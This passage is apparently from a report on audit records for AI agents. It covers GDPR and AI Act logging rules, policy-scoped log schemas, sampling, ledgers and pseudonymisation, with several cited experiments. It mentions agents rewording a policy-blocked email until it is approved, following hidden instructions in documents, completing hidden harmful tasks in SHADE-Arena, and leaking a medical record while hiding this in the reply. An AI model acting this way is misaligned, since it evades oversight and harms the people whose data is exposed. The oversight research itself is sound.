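These terms cover only the copies that OpenAI holds. If an operator signs a zero-retention agreement with its model provider but writes every prompt into its own audit log, it still keeps the data that the agreement was supposed to eliminate. A court could order the operator to preserve that log or hand it over.

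Courts have ordered disclosure as well as preservation. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. The company routinely keeps tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only some of it, but the court refused, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

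The case confirms that strangers can end up seeing stored records, but it doesn't show that auditing caused the exposure. OpenAI had kept billions of logs for its own business reasons. An operator who keeps audit records on top of such logs adds to an existing risk.

### What the law requires

The GDPR limits logging but does not ban it. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, and allows an organisation to keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. It also forbids reuse for an incompatible purpose, so an employer that collected approval logs for audits would have trouble justifying their use to rank its managers. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with several exceptions.

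The EU's AI Act pulls in the other direction for the systems it classes as high-risk. On top of the Article 12 duty to allow automatic logging, Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and deploy these systems to keep the logs under their control. The two laws compare as follows:

| | GDPR | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | Only the personal data that a stated purpose requires | Events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works |
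| How long to keep it | No longer than the purpose requires | At least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise |
| Requests for deletion | The organisation must comply unless an exception applies, such as a legal duty to keep the data or a need for it in a legal claim | No separate rule |
| Starting date | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law |

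The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is subject to data-protection law, but the GDPR's right to erasure is itself subject to legal duties such as that minimum. An operator can usually avoid this circular conflict because Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of events, while the GDPR covers personal data. Article 12 mostly doesn't say that the log must include payloads, so a log of events with few personal details could satisfy both laws. Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, is an exception, because the AI Act expressly requires those logs to include the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who checked the result.

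The two laws are therefore mostly compatible. The AI Act sets a minimum for which events an operator records and how long it keeps the records, and the GDPR limits how much the records may contain about people. Because of the AI Act's minimum, an operator of a high-risk system can't rely on its model provider's logs if the provider deletes them after 30 days.

The privacy objection has more legal force outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The agent in the email case is probably not high-risk, although an agent that scored individual customers' credit would be. Until December 2027, even the operator of a credit-scoring agent cannot cite the AI Act's logging duty to refuse an erasure request. An operator without a legal duty to keep the records will usually have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in them that outweighs the interests of the people in them.

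Suppose a customer asked for erasure two months after the email, while the consultant's complaint was still open. The operator could probably keep the email and the attachment, because it needs them for a possible legal claim. Keeping the database rows of customers who appeared in neither would be much harder to justify. The operator might try to meet the request by keeping only a hash of those rows or by destroying the key to an encrypted copy, but it is harder to say whether either method would take the data outside the GDPR.

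Minimisation also applies to data that never leaves the firm. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that, on a strict reading, unnecessary sharing between a firm's own agents could breach the GDPR, American health-privacy rules and Quebec's privacy law. They add that this is not legal guidance and that the legal status of these internal messages remains open.

### Why a person harmed by an agent needs the record

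The strongest reply to the privacy objection is that a person harmed by an agent needs the record too. Suppose the spreadsheet identified the island's only bakery. The bakery's owner did not ask for the email and has no copy of it, so if the operator kept nothing, the owner would have to rely on whatever the consultant chose to reveal. On this view, the objection is right that the records contain sensitive data, that storing them is risky and that the law limits them, but wrong to assume that the people in the records gain nothing from them.

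Data-protection law supports the reply. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to find out who has received their data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that this normally means the actual recipients, not just categories of them. An operator with no record of its agent's emails could not tell the bakery's owner who had received their data.

In a second case from 2023, a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his customer data. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why the bank had consulted it, but not which employees had done so on the bank's instructions, unless he needed their names to exercise his rights. Even then, the bank had to take the employees' rights into account. A customer who asks what an agent did with their file is in a similar position, and the ruling suggests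 that an operator can answer without naming its staff.

Records also let people discover that an agent has violated their privacy. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent but returned an appointment confirmation that showed no sign of this. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that privacy controls must cover the whole run, because sensitive data can leak at any step. For similar reasons, El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend that regulated firms record every channel before they deploy agents, and limit how long they keep the logs.

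Operators can benefit from missing records as well. In the copyright case, OpenAI has described its limits on sharing ChatGPT logs as protecting users' privacy, while the newspapers accuse it of hiding and destroying evidence, the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). OpenAI calls the allegations false, and in August 2026 it told the court it had not violated the preservation order, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. Whoever is right, a company can sincerely care about its users' privacy and still be glad that its opponents can't see the logs. An auditor should therefore ask whether the people in the data, or only the operator, would want the record gone.

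The reply doesn't justify keeping everything. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only what the agent did that involved them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. A much smaller record could supply this. Storing records also raises a question of fairness, because thousands of customers bear the risk so that the few who are harmed will have evidence. As with costs, the operator can't identify those few in advance.

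The record also helps injured people only if they can use it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen for their detail, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces of what the agent did, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an agent's action. An operator that logs everything and shows it to no one outside exposes its customers to the risks of a record without giving them its benefits. The study covers only what developers have made public, so it may have missed some operators' complaint procedures.

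## Recording only what the policies need

An operator can make its records cheaper and less intrusive by recording less. It can choose separately which events to record, which fields of each event to keep and which runs to cover. The firm in the email case could log approvals and sent emails but no model calls, keep the recipient's address but not the email's text, and do this for every run or for one run in twenty.

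The rule for what to keep has to be set before the run starts, because an operator that chooses afterwards can leave out whatever looks bad. Even a rule set in good faith can fail, in different ways for events, fields and runs.

### Which events

*Auditable Agents* limits the record to actions that a policy could apply to: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and hand-offs to other agents. The firm can therefore omit the model call that drafted the email and still check P1 (prior approval of the recipient and attachment) and P2 (a sanitising step between protected data and any external call).

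Leaving out events makes gaps in the log ambiguous. If no sanitising step appears, either none took place or the firm doesn't log that kind of step. *Auditable Agents* describes the same problem for whole phases of a run and suggests marking the start and end of each phase, but leaves the problem open. A firm can avoid much of the ambiguity by logging either every event of a given type or none. If it logs every use of the sanitiser and the logger was working, a missing entry is good evidence that the sanitiser didn't run.

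Auditors may need a record of failed attempts, even though agents can produce many of them. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a manager approves the second version. A log of only successful actions would show one approved email. The auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had done the job properly or had kept rewording a forbidden message until it got through.

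### Which fields

To derive a policy-scoped schema, the operator asks what a checker would compare under each policy, then writes down every value in the comparison and the event it comes from. For the three policies in the email case, this gives:

| Policy | What the checker compares | Fields needed | Payload needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: prior approval of recipient and attachment | Each external email with earlier approvals | Email: time, recipient, attachment's hash. Approval: decision, time, approver, recipient, attachment's hash | None |
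| P2: sanitising before external calls | The order of three types of event | Database query: time, protected-data label. Sanitising step: time, data it worked on. External call: time, destination | None |
| P3: no information that identifies a customer | What the email reveals with what its reader could work out | Email: body and attachment. The reader's prior knowledge, which no log contains | Body and attachment |

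P1 and P2 both use the email's time and recipient, so together they need twelve fields, plus a run identifier to link the entries. The list includes the consultant and the manager but none of the customers whose payments were late, who have the strongest claim to privacy. The firm can still check two of its three policies on every run.

However, the consultant's complaint falls under P3, so a reviewer can't settle it from the twelve fields. Recording the email's body and attachment as well would give the reviewer something to judge, and the firm could still leave out the query results, the instructions to the model and the earlier drafts. The extra data would mainly expose customers whose details had already left the firm in the email, and who are also the most likely to need the evidence.

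#### How much smaller the record becomes

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that stores eight things about each action: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources the agent had consumed, the versions of its code, and who delegated the task. An event took up 512 bytes on disk, including the data that protects it from tampering. A task with 20 events therefore needs about 10 kilobytes, whereas LangGraph saved 5.10 megabytes per task with its default settings. An operator running 10,000 tasks a day would store about 37 gigabytes a year instead of 18.6 terabytes.

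Real records would be larger, because the researchers used synthetic events with short contents. The saving comes entirely from leaving out long texts. Their structured events were 75% larger than plain log lines about the same actions, not counting tamper protection.

Structure makes the record easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs, then searched for them by keyword and by structured field. For one safety check, the keyword search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while the field search returned only the correct one. For a delegated action, the keyword search returned 13 matches and the field search returned one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries. They also compared structured records only with plain text logs, so a mature logging product might do better than the keyword search.

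A general schema can also miss a field that a particular firm needs. The eight items don't include a label for protected data, so a program checking P2 would have to infer from the database's name whether the data is protected.

#### Tracing tools

Most operators start with a tracing tool, which records an agent's steps so that developers can debug it, rather than with their policies. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, mainstream tracing tools, including LangSmith and those based on the OpenTelemetry standard, capture prompts, tool calls and the flow of execution. *Auditable Agents* warns that a dashboard with prompts and tool names may still lack approvals, data categories and the identity of the caller.

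In the email case, the logged prompts would contain the customers' rows, and the log still wouldn't be enough to check P1 or P2. What a tool stores depends on its version and settings, so an operator should compare the entries its own installation writes with a list like the one above.

### Why one missing field is enough

The schema needs to be derived carefully because, by a proposition in *Auditable Agents*, a policy is undecidable if a required field is missing, however many events the operator logs. Let F be the set of fields that a policy π requires. The *evidence steps* for π are the steps of the run whose fields could help to decide it. For P1, these are the emails and the approvals. For each evidence step *s*, let R(*s*) be the set of all fields about that step that survive in any log entry. The proof has four steps.

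1. A verdict of "comply" or "violate" requires every field in F to appear in R(*s*) for at least one evidence step.
2. Suppose that one required field, *f*, appears in R(*s*) for none of them.
3. Pool the surviving fields from all the evidence steps. The pool doesn't contain *f*.
4. F is therefore not contained in the pool, the condition in step 1 fails, and the verdict is undecidable.

Adding more entries of the same kind doesn't help, because they also lack *f*. Logging more emails without the attachment's hash doesn't make them any easier to check against P1.

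The result follows almost entirely from Step 1, which is close to a definition. The paper calls the result consequential but not deep. Two example runs show why the condition is reasonable. In one, the manager approves a spreadsheet and the agent sends it. In the other, the manager approves the same spreadsheet, but the agent sends a different one to the same person. If the log omits the hash of what the agent sent, the two runs leave identical records. Any checker must then give both the same verdict, and a definite verdict would be wrong for one of them.

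The condition is too strict in some cases. If a complete approval log contains no approval, the email broke P1 whatever was attached to it, and the checker can detect this without the hash. Without the hash, the checker can sometimes establish a violation but can never establish compliance. This matters most to an honest operator, who couldn't use the record to clear an agent that had done nothing wrong.

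Meeting the condition isn't enough either. Suppose the log records the recipient for the approval but not for the email. The pool contains a recipient, so the condition holds, but the checker has nothing to compare it with. This is why the table lists fields separately for each event.

*Auditable Agents* points out that if every entry omitted a field and the surviving content holds no trace of it, no later analysis can recover it. The operator might find a missing email recipient in the mail server's log, but it can't rely on another system having recorded what its own did not.

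### What readers do when the field is missing

When a log lacks a field that a program needs, the program can return "undecidable", but a language model reading the same log may guess. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* tested this on 64 cases from a simulated bank, where agents had carried out tasks such as paying bills. Before each action, the agent was asked to write a short account of what it was doing and to cite its inputs by labels such as "in-3". Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs and answered questions including which earlier records contained the value that the agent had submitted, such as an account number, and which of those records the agent had cited.

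Adding the agent's own account to the tool log didn't help the models find the value. Luna identified the right records in 60 of 64 cases with the tool log alone, but in 55 with the account added, which gave it 18% more text to read. Sonnet went from 64 to 63. The drop could be chance, as there were only 13 distinct tasks. Adding the original inputs, including the user's request, was more useful. Luna then got all 64 right, and both models could check whether the user had mentioned the value at all.

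Adding the agent's account to the tool log made the models' answers to the citation question worse. With only the log, neither model made an unsupported claim, because both correctly replied that they couldn't tell what the agent had cited. The account supplied the labels, but nothing in the log linked a label to a record. With the account added, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet made 28. Of these, 18 of Luna's and 23 of Sonnet's happened to match the full record, so a test that compared answers only with the truth would have marked them correct.

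The researchers then added a small table that linked each label to a record and contained no document text. In the 28 cases that depended on the table, Luna went from 0 supported answers to 21, and Sonnet from 0 to 24. With the table, the two models still went wrong in 12 to 16 of the 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table.

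The investigators were all models, and people might guess more or less often. Still, a few bytes linking labels to records were more useful than paragraphs of the agent's explanation. Operators who use language models to read logs should also have a program check that the required fields are present before a model gives a verdict.

### Reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and whether an audit record should include this text is disputed. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action that the model proposed but deliberately exclude the reasoning. They argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions and raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log them.

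Some guidance for agent developers instead recommends logging how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. Wang and colleagues compare logging methods by five types of content, including reasoning, but they count only reasoning that the agent explicitly exposes.

The argument for keeping traces is that a record of actions alone doesn't explain why the agent took them. If a document contained a hidden instruction to email an outsider, a trace might show the agent following it. A trace might also show that the agent considered skipping an approval and rejected the plan, which would be worth knowing even though the agent broke no rule.

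But a trace is the model's own account, and the reasons it gives may not be what caused its action. The bank experiment shows this limit on a small scale, since even with the complete table of labels, an auditor could establish which record the agent had cited but not that the agent had relied on it. Traces also put privacy at risk, as the *AgentLeak* tests of logs suggested.

None of the three policies in the email case depends on a trace. A list of the sources the agent had read, with a hash of each, would show that it read the document with the hidden instruction before it sent the email, which is most of what an investigator needs. Leaving traces out therefore seems the better default for an audit record. Developers who want traces for debugging can keep them separately for a few days, with tighter access. An operator whose policies require reasons, for example for refusing a loan, should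 record the stated reason as a field of the decision.

### Which runs

Suppose the operator keeps the records of a random 5% of runs, and 20 runs contain a violation. Each of those 20 has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that all of them are left out is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The sample therefore has about a 64% chance of containing at least one violation, which someone still has to notice.

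The odds are much worse for a single disputed run. If the consultant complains about one email, there is a 5% chance that the firm kept that run.

| Share of runs kept | Chance of having a given disputed run | Chance of having at least one of 20 violations | Violations needed for a 95% chance of having one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | 14 |

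The figures apply when each violation occurs in a separate run and runs are selected without regard to what happened in them. If the agent commits all 20 violations in one run, the 5% sample has a 5% chance of containing any of them.

The strongest reason to discard most runs and keep a random sample is to protect the people whose data the runs contain. Random samples are good for measuring how often something goes wrong. At 10,000 runs a day, a 5% sample yields 15,000 runs a month, and if 1% of all runs broke a rule, the estimate from the sample would normally fall between about 0.84% and 1.16%. But auditors can draw a random sample from a complete archive just as easily. Sampling also isn't an especially good way to save disk space, since storing each distinct piece of data once can save nearly as much without losing a run.

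An operator that does sample should choose whole runs. If it instead keeps 5% of events at random, the chance of keeping both an email and its approval is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. The chance of keeping all three events that P2 needs is one in 8,000. An email kept without its approval would also look like a violation.

#### Keeping runs after a trigger

An alternative is to keep the full record of a run when something in it looks risky. In the email case, the trigger could be an external email sent after the agent had read protected data, a call that a check had blocked, or a refusal by a manager. The trigger may come at the end of a run, as the email does, so the software has to store every run temporarily and decide whether to keep it once it ends.

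Whether the firm would have the disputed run depends entirely on its choice of trigger. In *AgentLeak*, for example, a trigger that examined only final answers would have missed most of the leaking runs.

Triggers can also keep more records than the operator expects. At Aegis's false-alarm rate of 1.2%, about 21% of harmless runs with 20 calls would contain at least one false flag if the mistakes were independent (1 − 0.988^20 ≈ 0.21). In practice the mistakes would probably cluster in agents that use certain database queries. A smaller share of harmless runs would then be flagged overall, but the system would keep a nearly complete record of what those agents did.

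#### Shorter retention for low-risk events

The operator can also record every run and delete the less important parts sooner. The firm might keep the agent's lookups of public web pages for a week, query results for a month, and approvals and sent emails for a year. At 10,000 tasks a day, a month of LangGraph's full records takes up about 1.5 terabytes, or 150 gigabytes if the store keeps only one copy of each piece. The total stops growing after the first month.

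| Method | Chance of having a disputed run in full | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of runs | 5% | Estimating how often agents break rules | Loses most individual disputes |
| Runs that trip a trigger | All or nothing, depending on the trigger | Risks that the operator foresaw | Misses unforeseen risks |
| All runs, payloads deleted after 30 days | 100% for 30 days, then none | Complaints that arrive quickly | Late complaints |

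Short retention works best for the email case because the consultant complained the next day. It is also the easiest option to combine with a complaint procedure, since a complaint can suspend deletion for that run. But it protects the customers less than never storing their data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems covers the log of events, so an operator could usually delete the payloads earlier.

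### Questions nobody foresaw

The main objection to recording selectively is that nobody knows in advance which questions an auditor will ask. An operator derives its schema from current policies, but a later dispute may depend on a field it didn't record. By the proposition above, the auditor will then be unable to answer the question.

The objection is weaker for the operator's own rules. A firm normally judges an agent by the rules in force when the agent acted, so it can add the fields for a new rule on the day it adopts the rule. The objection is stronger for complaints, lawsuits and new kinds of attack, because the operator doesn't choose the questions they raise. After an incident, for example, a firm might want to know whether any of its agents had ever emailed an address that the user had not mentioned.

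#### Ledgers written before the question

In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short record of an agent's run was enough to check the run against policies that the record's writer had never seen. One language model read each run once and wrote a *ledger*, a factual account of what the agent had done, with a target length of about 1,100 tokens. This model saw no policy and was told not to make judgments. A second model later read the ledger and a single policy, but not the original run, and scored how suspicious the run was from 1 to 10.

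The test used 900 runs, 300 from each of three collections. In SHADE-Arena, agents do office tasks, and in half of the chosen runs the agent had also completed a hidden harmful task. τ-bench covers airline and retail customer service, and τ²-bench covers telecoms support. The researchers wrote their policies for these stored runs and used scripts to compute the correct answers. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, wrote and read the ledgers. For comparison, it and the larger Gemma 4 31B read the full runs.

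The table gives the smaller model's *AUC*, the chance that it gives a higher suspicion score to a run that broke the policy than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

| Test | Ledger only | Ledger plus full action log | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forbidden action, SHADE-Arena | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.884 |
| The same policies in plainer words | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.847 |
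| Policies that combine several facts, SHADE-Arena | 0.777 | 0.691 | 0.703 |
| One forbidden action, τ-bench | 0.938 | 0.911 | 0.830 |
| The same policies in plainer words | 0.920 | 0.789 | 0.769 |
| Sabotage while operating a computer | 0.770 | 0.878 | 0.896 |

The ledger was significantly more accurate than the full run on four of eight policy sets, and the researchers detected no difference on the other four. Its largest gain on SHADE-Arena was for a rule against emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, where it scored 0.840 and the full run scored 0.591. The larger model scored only 0.630 on that rule with the full run. Adding the full log to the ledger worsened results on two sets, which fits the bank experiment. A small model seems to miss the relevant fact among tens of thousands of tokens.

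Ledgers also reduce the tokens needed for reading. Checking one SHADE-Arena run against eight policies, one at a time, took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including those used to write it, and 240,000 by rereading the run each time. A single check took slightly more tokens with a ledger, so the savings on these runs began with the second policy. The savings depend on checking policies separately. When the researchers put ten policies into one prompt in another test, rereading was about as accurate as using a ledger and took about as many tokens.

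#### Where ledgers fail

Ledgers did badly when the answer depended on content. In the computer-use test, the evidence was in long files and command outputs, which the ledger mostly left out. On two policies about what a message said or whether the user had asked for something, the ledger scored 0.127 below the full run. One of these policies, very close to P3, forbade sending a person's private information to anyone else. On the telecoms runs, where customers also operated tools, ledgers often didn't record who had acted, and the reader blamed the agent for things the customer had done.

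Ledgers are also less exact than fields that software records directly. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, and found that the ledger recorded this detail next to the action in 71% of cases. A simple script that listed each call's arguments scored 0.963 on τ-bench's single-action policies, better than the ledger, though in half of the runs it could read arguments that the models didn't see. On policies that combined several facts, the script scored 0.496, no better than guessing. It left out the user's messages, so it had the missing-field problem too.

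The experiment partly answers the objection by showing that a record written without knowledge of the policies can be used to settle many later questions about who did what to whom. The researchers got these results from SHADE-Arena runs with the agents' hidden reasoning removed. But the new policies resembled one another and mostly concerned emails, purchases and account changes, and the plainer versions changed only the wording of the rules. Nobody tested an agent that was trying to mislead the record's writer.

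Nagarajan and colleagues advise operators to keep the original runs, because if a ledger omits a fact, every later check will miss it. They also note that ledgers contain personal data and need the same access controls as the runs. Used this way, ledgers reduce the reading an audit requires, but they add to what the operator stores and don't protect anyone's privacy.

#### A record for the email firm

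For most firms, a mix of rules is better than any single rule. The firm in the email case could keep the twelve fields for every run for a year, since they are small, contain no customers' data and help answer many questions beyond P1 and P2. It could keep the bodies and attachments of external emails for 90 days, and everything else for 30 days or not at all. If it received a complaint about a run, it would suspend deletion for that run.

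This arrangement would have kept everything relevant to the consultant's complaint. It would fail if the bakery's owner learned of the email in the fifth month. By then, the firm could show who received the email, when, and with whose approval, but not what it revealed. The firm would have to ask the consultant for a copy, and could use the stored hash to check whether the attachment was the one the agent sent.

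## Redaction, pseudonyms and comparison facts

Even a record cut down to what the policies need will contain some customer data, such as the emails and attachments that the firm in the email case keeps for 90 days. The firm can hide the most sensitive details in what it keeps, but its method affects which questions an auditor can answer later.

### Four ways to hide a value

Suppose an employee asks an agent about customer 2093 and the agent reads the records of customer 4417. An auditor can detect the mistake by comparing the two numbers. An operator that doesn't want the numbers in its records has four options:

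- *Deletion* removes the value, and sometimes the whole field. The auditor learns only that the agent read some records.
- A *placeholder* such as "[CUSTOMER]" shows that a value was there and what kind it was. Every customer gets the same placeholder, so the auditor can't tell whether two entries concern the same one.
- A *pseudonym* is a token that stands consistently for one identity. If 2093 becomes "K7" and 4417 becomes "M2", the auditor can see that the customers differ without learning who they are.
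- A *comparison fact* is a recorded answer to a question about hidden values. The operator's software compares the numbers itself, writes down "these records do not belong to the requested customer" and drops both numbers.

*Redaction* strictly means deletion or placeholders, though people often use the word for all four. Software can make pseudonyms by combining each identifier with a secret key and hashing the result. With the same key, a customer always gets the same token, and an outsider without the key can't work out a known customer's token and search the log for it. If the operator uses one key for every run, both auditors and attackers can follow a customer from run to run. With a new key for each run, the tokens match only within that run.

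The table shows what happens to the three policies when the operator hides names and addresses in each of these ways.

| Method | P1: prior approval of recipient and attachment | P2: sanitising before external calls | P3: no information that identifies a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Undecidable without the recipient | Decidable if the log still shows that the call was external | Undecidable, and a violation may leave no trace |
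| Placeholder | Undecidable, because all recipients look alike | Decidable if the log still shows that the call was external | Can reveal that the email contained a name, but can't show that it was harmless |
| Pseudonym | Decidable if the approval and the email use the same key | Decidable if the log still shows that the call was external | Can reveal a name, and whether two mentions refer to the same person |
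| Comparison fact | Decidable if the software recorded that recipient and file match an earlier approval | Decidable if the software recorded that the recipient is outside the firm | Decidable only for the identifiers that the software compared |

Placeholders can lead a checker to the wrong result on P1. If the redacted record shows that the manager approved an email to "[EMAIL]" and the agent sent one to "[EMAIL]", a checker that only compares the text will return "comply", even if the agent wrote to a stranger. The checker has to treat a placeholder as a missing value.

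Hiding customers' names doesn't affect P2. But if the recipient's whole address is hidden, the program can't tell whether the email left the firm. Keeping the part after the "@" usually solves this.

Placeholders are more useful than deletion for P3. If the redacted copy reads "[NAME] is ninety days overdue", the reviewer knows the email contained a name, but silently deleting the name would make the email look harmless. A placeholder in "Dear [NAME]" probably stands for the consultant. A pseudonym would confirm this, because the same token would appear in the greeting and the recipient field.

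None of the methods hides the identity of a customer that is the only bakery on its island. The phrase "bakery, north island" contains no name or account number for the software to replace, so it would probably stay in the record. That would help the reviewer, but it could also identify the customer.

### Before storage or at export

The operator can hide values before it stores the record or only when it exports a copy for somebody else. Hiding them before storage protects customers against hackers, dishonest staff and court orders, because the operator no longer has the data. But nobody can undo a mistake, such as removing an invoice number that the software took for a phone number. The software also has to make every comparison before it hides the values, so the operator must know in advance which comparisons an auditor will want.

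Hiding values at export protects customers only from the recipient, since the operator still holds the full record. But the operator can prepare different copies for a regulator and an outside engineer, and can make a better copy if the first is useless. It can also redact stored records later, although this needs special preparation if each entry contains the hash of the one before.

An auditor has to trust the operator more with comparison facts than with pseudonyms, because the operator's own software makes the comparison. With pseudonyms, the auditor makes it, though the operator could still assign the tokens dishonestly. If the original values behind a comparison fact still exist, the auditor can ask to see them for a few randomly chosen runs and repeat the comparison.

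Data-protection law still applies to records that use pseudonyms. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, pseudonymised data are personal data if someone could link them to a person using additional information, such as the key.

### A test of exported records

Xu and colleagues measured how much an exported record reveals about a customer and whether it can still be used to repair a fault. They ran the tests on their scripted workflows, with invented customers. One workflow filters a file of transactions and delivers the selected records, another reconciles customers' totals, and a third combines transactions into a report. They planted seven kinds of fault, and 210 of the 240 runs in the final test contained a fault.

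The researchers exported the record of each run under 15 policies, ranging from the raw trace to metadata alone. A diagnostic program read each export and could propose changes to up to two settings at one stage of the workflow. Trusted software applied the changes, reran the workflow on a copy of the data and checked the output. This test is harder than asking the program to name the fault, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad repair.

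A simulated attacker searched the same exports for identifiers and scored each of 32 candidate customers by how well the text matched that customer's identifier or email address. It could decode common encodings and recognise disguised spellings such as "at" for "@". In a given run, only the requested customer and two other candidates had any records.

#### The wrong customer's records

In one run, the workflow should have delivered 64 records belonging to customer A, but it selected customer B and delivered 16 of B's records. The diagnostic program received five versions of the trace.

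The raw trace showed that the request named A but the rows belonged to B. The program changed a setting to make the workflow select the requested customer, and the rerun delivered A's 64 records. The pattern-based export had replaced both identifiers with placeholders, which the program correctly treated as unknown, so it made no change and the output still contained B's records. An export that deleted the identity fields gave the same result.

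The fourth version contained comparison facts, which recorded that none of the rows belonged to the requested customer and that all had the same owner. The fifth used pseudonyms, with one token for the requested customer and another for the rows' owner. With either version, the program made the same repair as with the raw trace. It never needed A's identity, because it chose the setting "requested" and the trusted software looked up the original request.

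The two redacted exports also failed to hide A. Both still contained A's email address, in encoded form, in a notification that the workflow had sent. The attacker decoded the address and matched it to the list. With the pattern-based export, A was the only customer with the top score. The redaction had also removed the evidence needed for the repair.

#### Results for all runs

The table gives the results for eight of the 15 policies. A faulty run counts as successful if its output was correct after the program finished, whether or not the program changed anything. Twenty of the planted faults did not damage the output, so a program that never changed anything would have scored 20 out of 210.

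| Export | Faulty runs with correct output (of 210) | Runs in which the attacker singled out the customer (of 240) | Runs that exposed the customer's full identifier or email (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Placeholders for text that matches fixed patterns | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Identity fields deleted | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub, default settings | 210 | 153 | 240 |
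| Presidio, default settings | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms with a new key for each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker singled out the customer less often from the raw trace than from the redacted ones only because of how the attack was scored. The raw trace exposed the requested customer every time, but it often exposed the other two customers as well, and an attack counted as a success only if one customer alone had the highest score. Redaction removed many of the other customers' identifiers, which broke the ties. A person reading the raw trace could still have identified the requested customer, because the request gives the name. An operator that tracked only unique identification could therefore wrongly conclude that it should stop redacting.

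In 240 runs, the pattern-based export exposed a full identifier in only 163, but the attacker singled out the customer in 225. It therefore succeeded in at least 62 runs using fragments, such as part of an account number. A simpler attacker that searched only for whole identifiers and some encoded forms singled out the customer in 49 runs.

Scrubadub and Presidio are open-source tools for finding and removing personal data. Scrubadub preserved every repair, mainly because it left the account numbers in place. Dictionary substitution swaps known identifiers for tokens but misses encoded copies, and the attacker could still single out the customer in 161 runs. The successful pseudonyms covered all four forms that an identity took in the notifications, including encoded headers and addresses with "at" and "dot" written out.

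These results are strong evidence that an operator can keep a comparison without keeping the identities. The two zeros for facts and pseudonyms are weaker evidence of privacy. The researchers designed the pseudonyms for the same identifier formats that the attacker searched for, so the zeros show only that the software covered those formats. The attacker didn't use a language model to guess identities from context and wouldn't have recognised the bakery. A real log would also contain identifying details that nobody had listed in advance.

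The researchers also tried a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, in place of the scripts. Over 144 runs, comparison facts let the diagnostic program detect all 36 faults that involved the wrong customer's records or a mixture of customers, and the attacker singled out nobody. With pattern-based redaction, the program detected none of the 36, and the attacker singled out the customer in 113 of the 144 runs. The model's own explanations and tool calls exposed the customer in 127 runs, even after the exporter had deleted the identity fields.

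#### Re-identification from row counts

Hiding identifiers doesn't stop an attacker who knows other facts about the customers. Xu and colleagues gave another attacker only the number of rows that each candidate customer had in the database, with no names to search for. The exports recorded how many rows the workflow had selected, so if exactly one customer had that many rows, the attacker named that customer.

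This worked in 97 of 240 runs under all 15 policies, including the one that exported only metadata. In the email case, a consultant who knew that one customer had 212 unpaid invoices could recognise that customer from a query that returned 212 rows. The fuller record described at the start includes a row count for each query, so it would identify some customers even without names. The twelve fields for P1 and P2 don't include a row count.

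In the export with comparison facts, the researchers removed seven counts, including the numbers of rows and bytes, but kept relations between counts, such as which of two stages handled more rows. The attacker then had nothing to match in any of the 240 runs, and the diagnostic program was still correct on all 210 faulty runs. This fix deals with only one attack. Totals, dates or unusual combinations of events could identify a customer in the same way, and Xu and colleagues didn't test those.

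#### Facts that another program couldn't use

The same people chose which facts to export and wrote the program that used them, so it isn't surprising that those facts were sufficient. Xu and colleagues therefore tested a separately written program on another 48 runs, 42 of them faulty. This second program looks for settings that satisfy every rule of the workflow and acts only if there is a single best choice.

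This program got all 42 faulty runs right with the raw trace and with pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts, and 28 with each form of redaction. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of no more than two runs, and comparison facts exceeded that limit by one.

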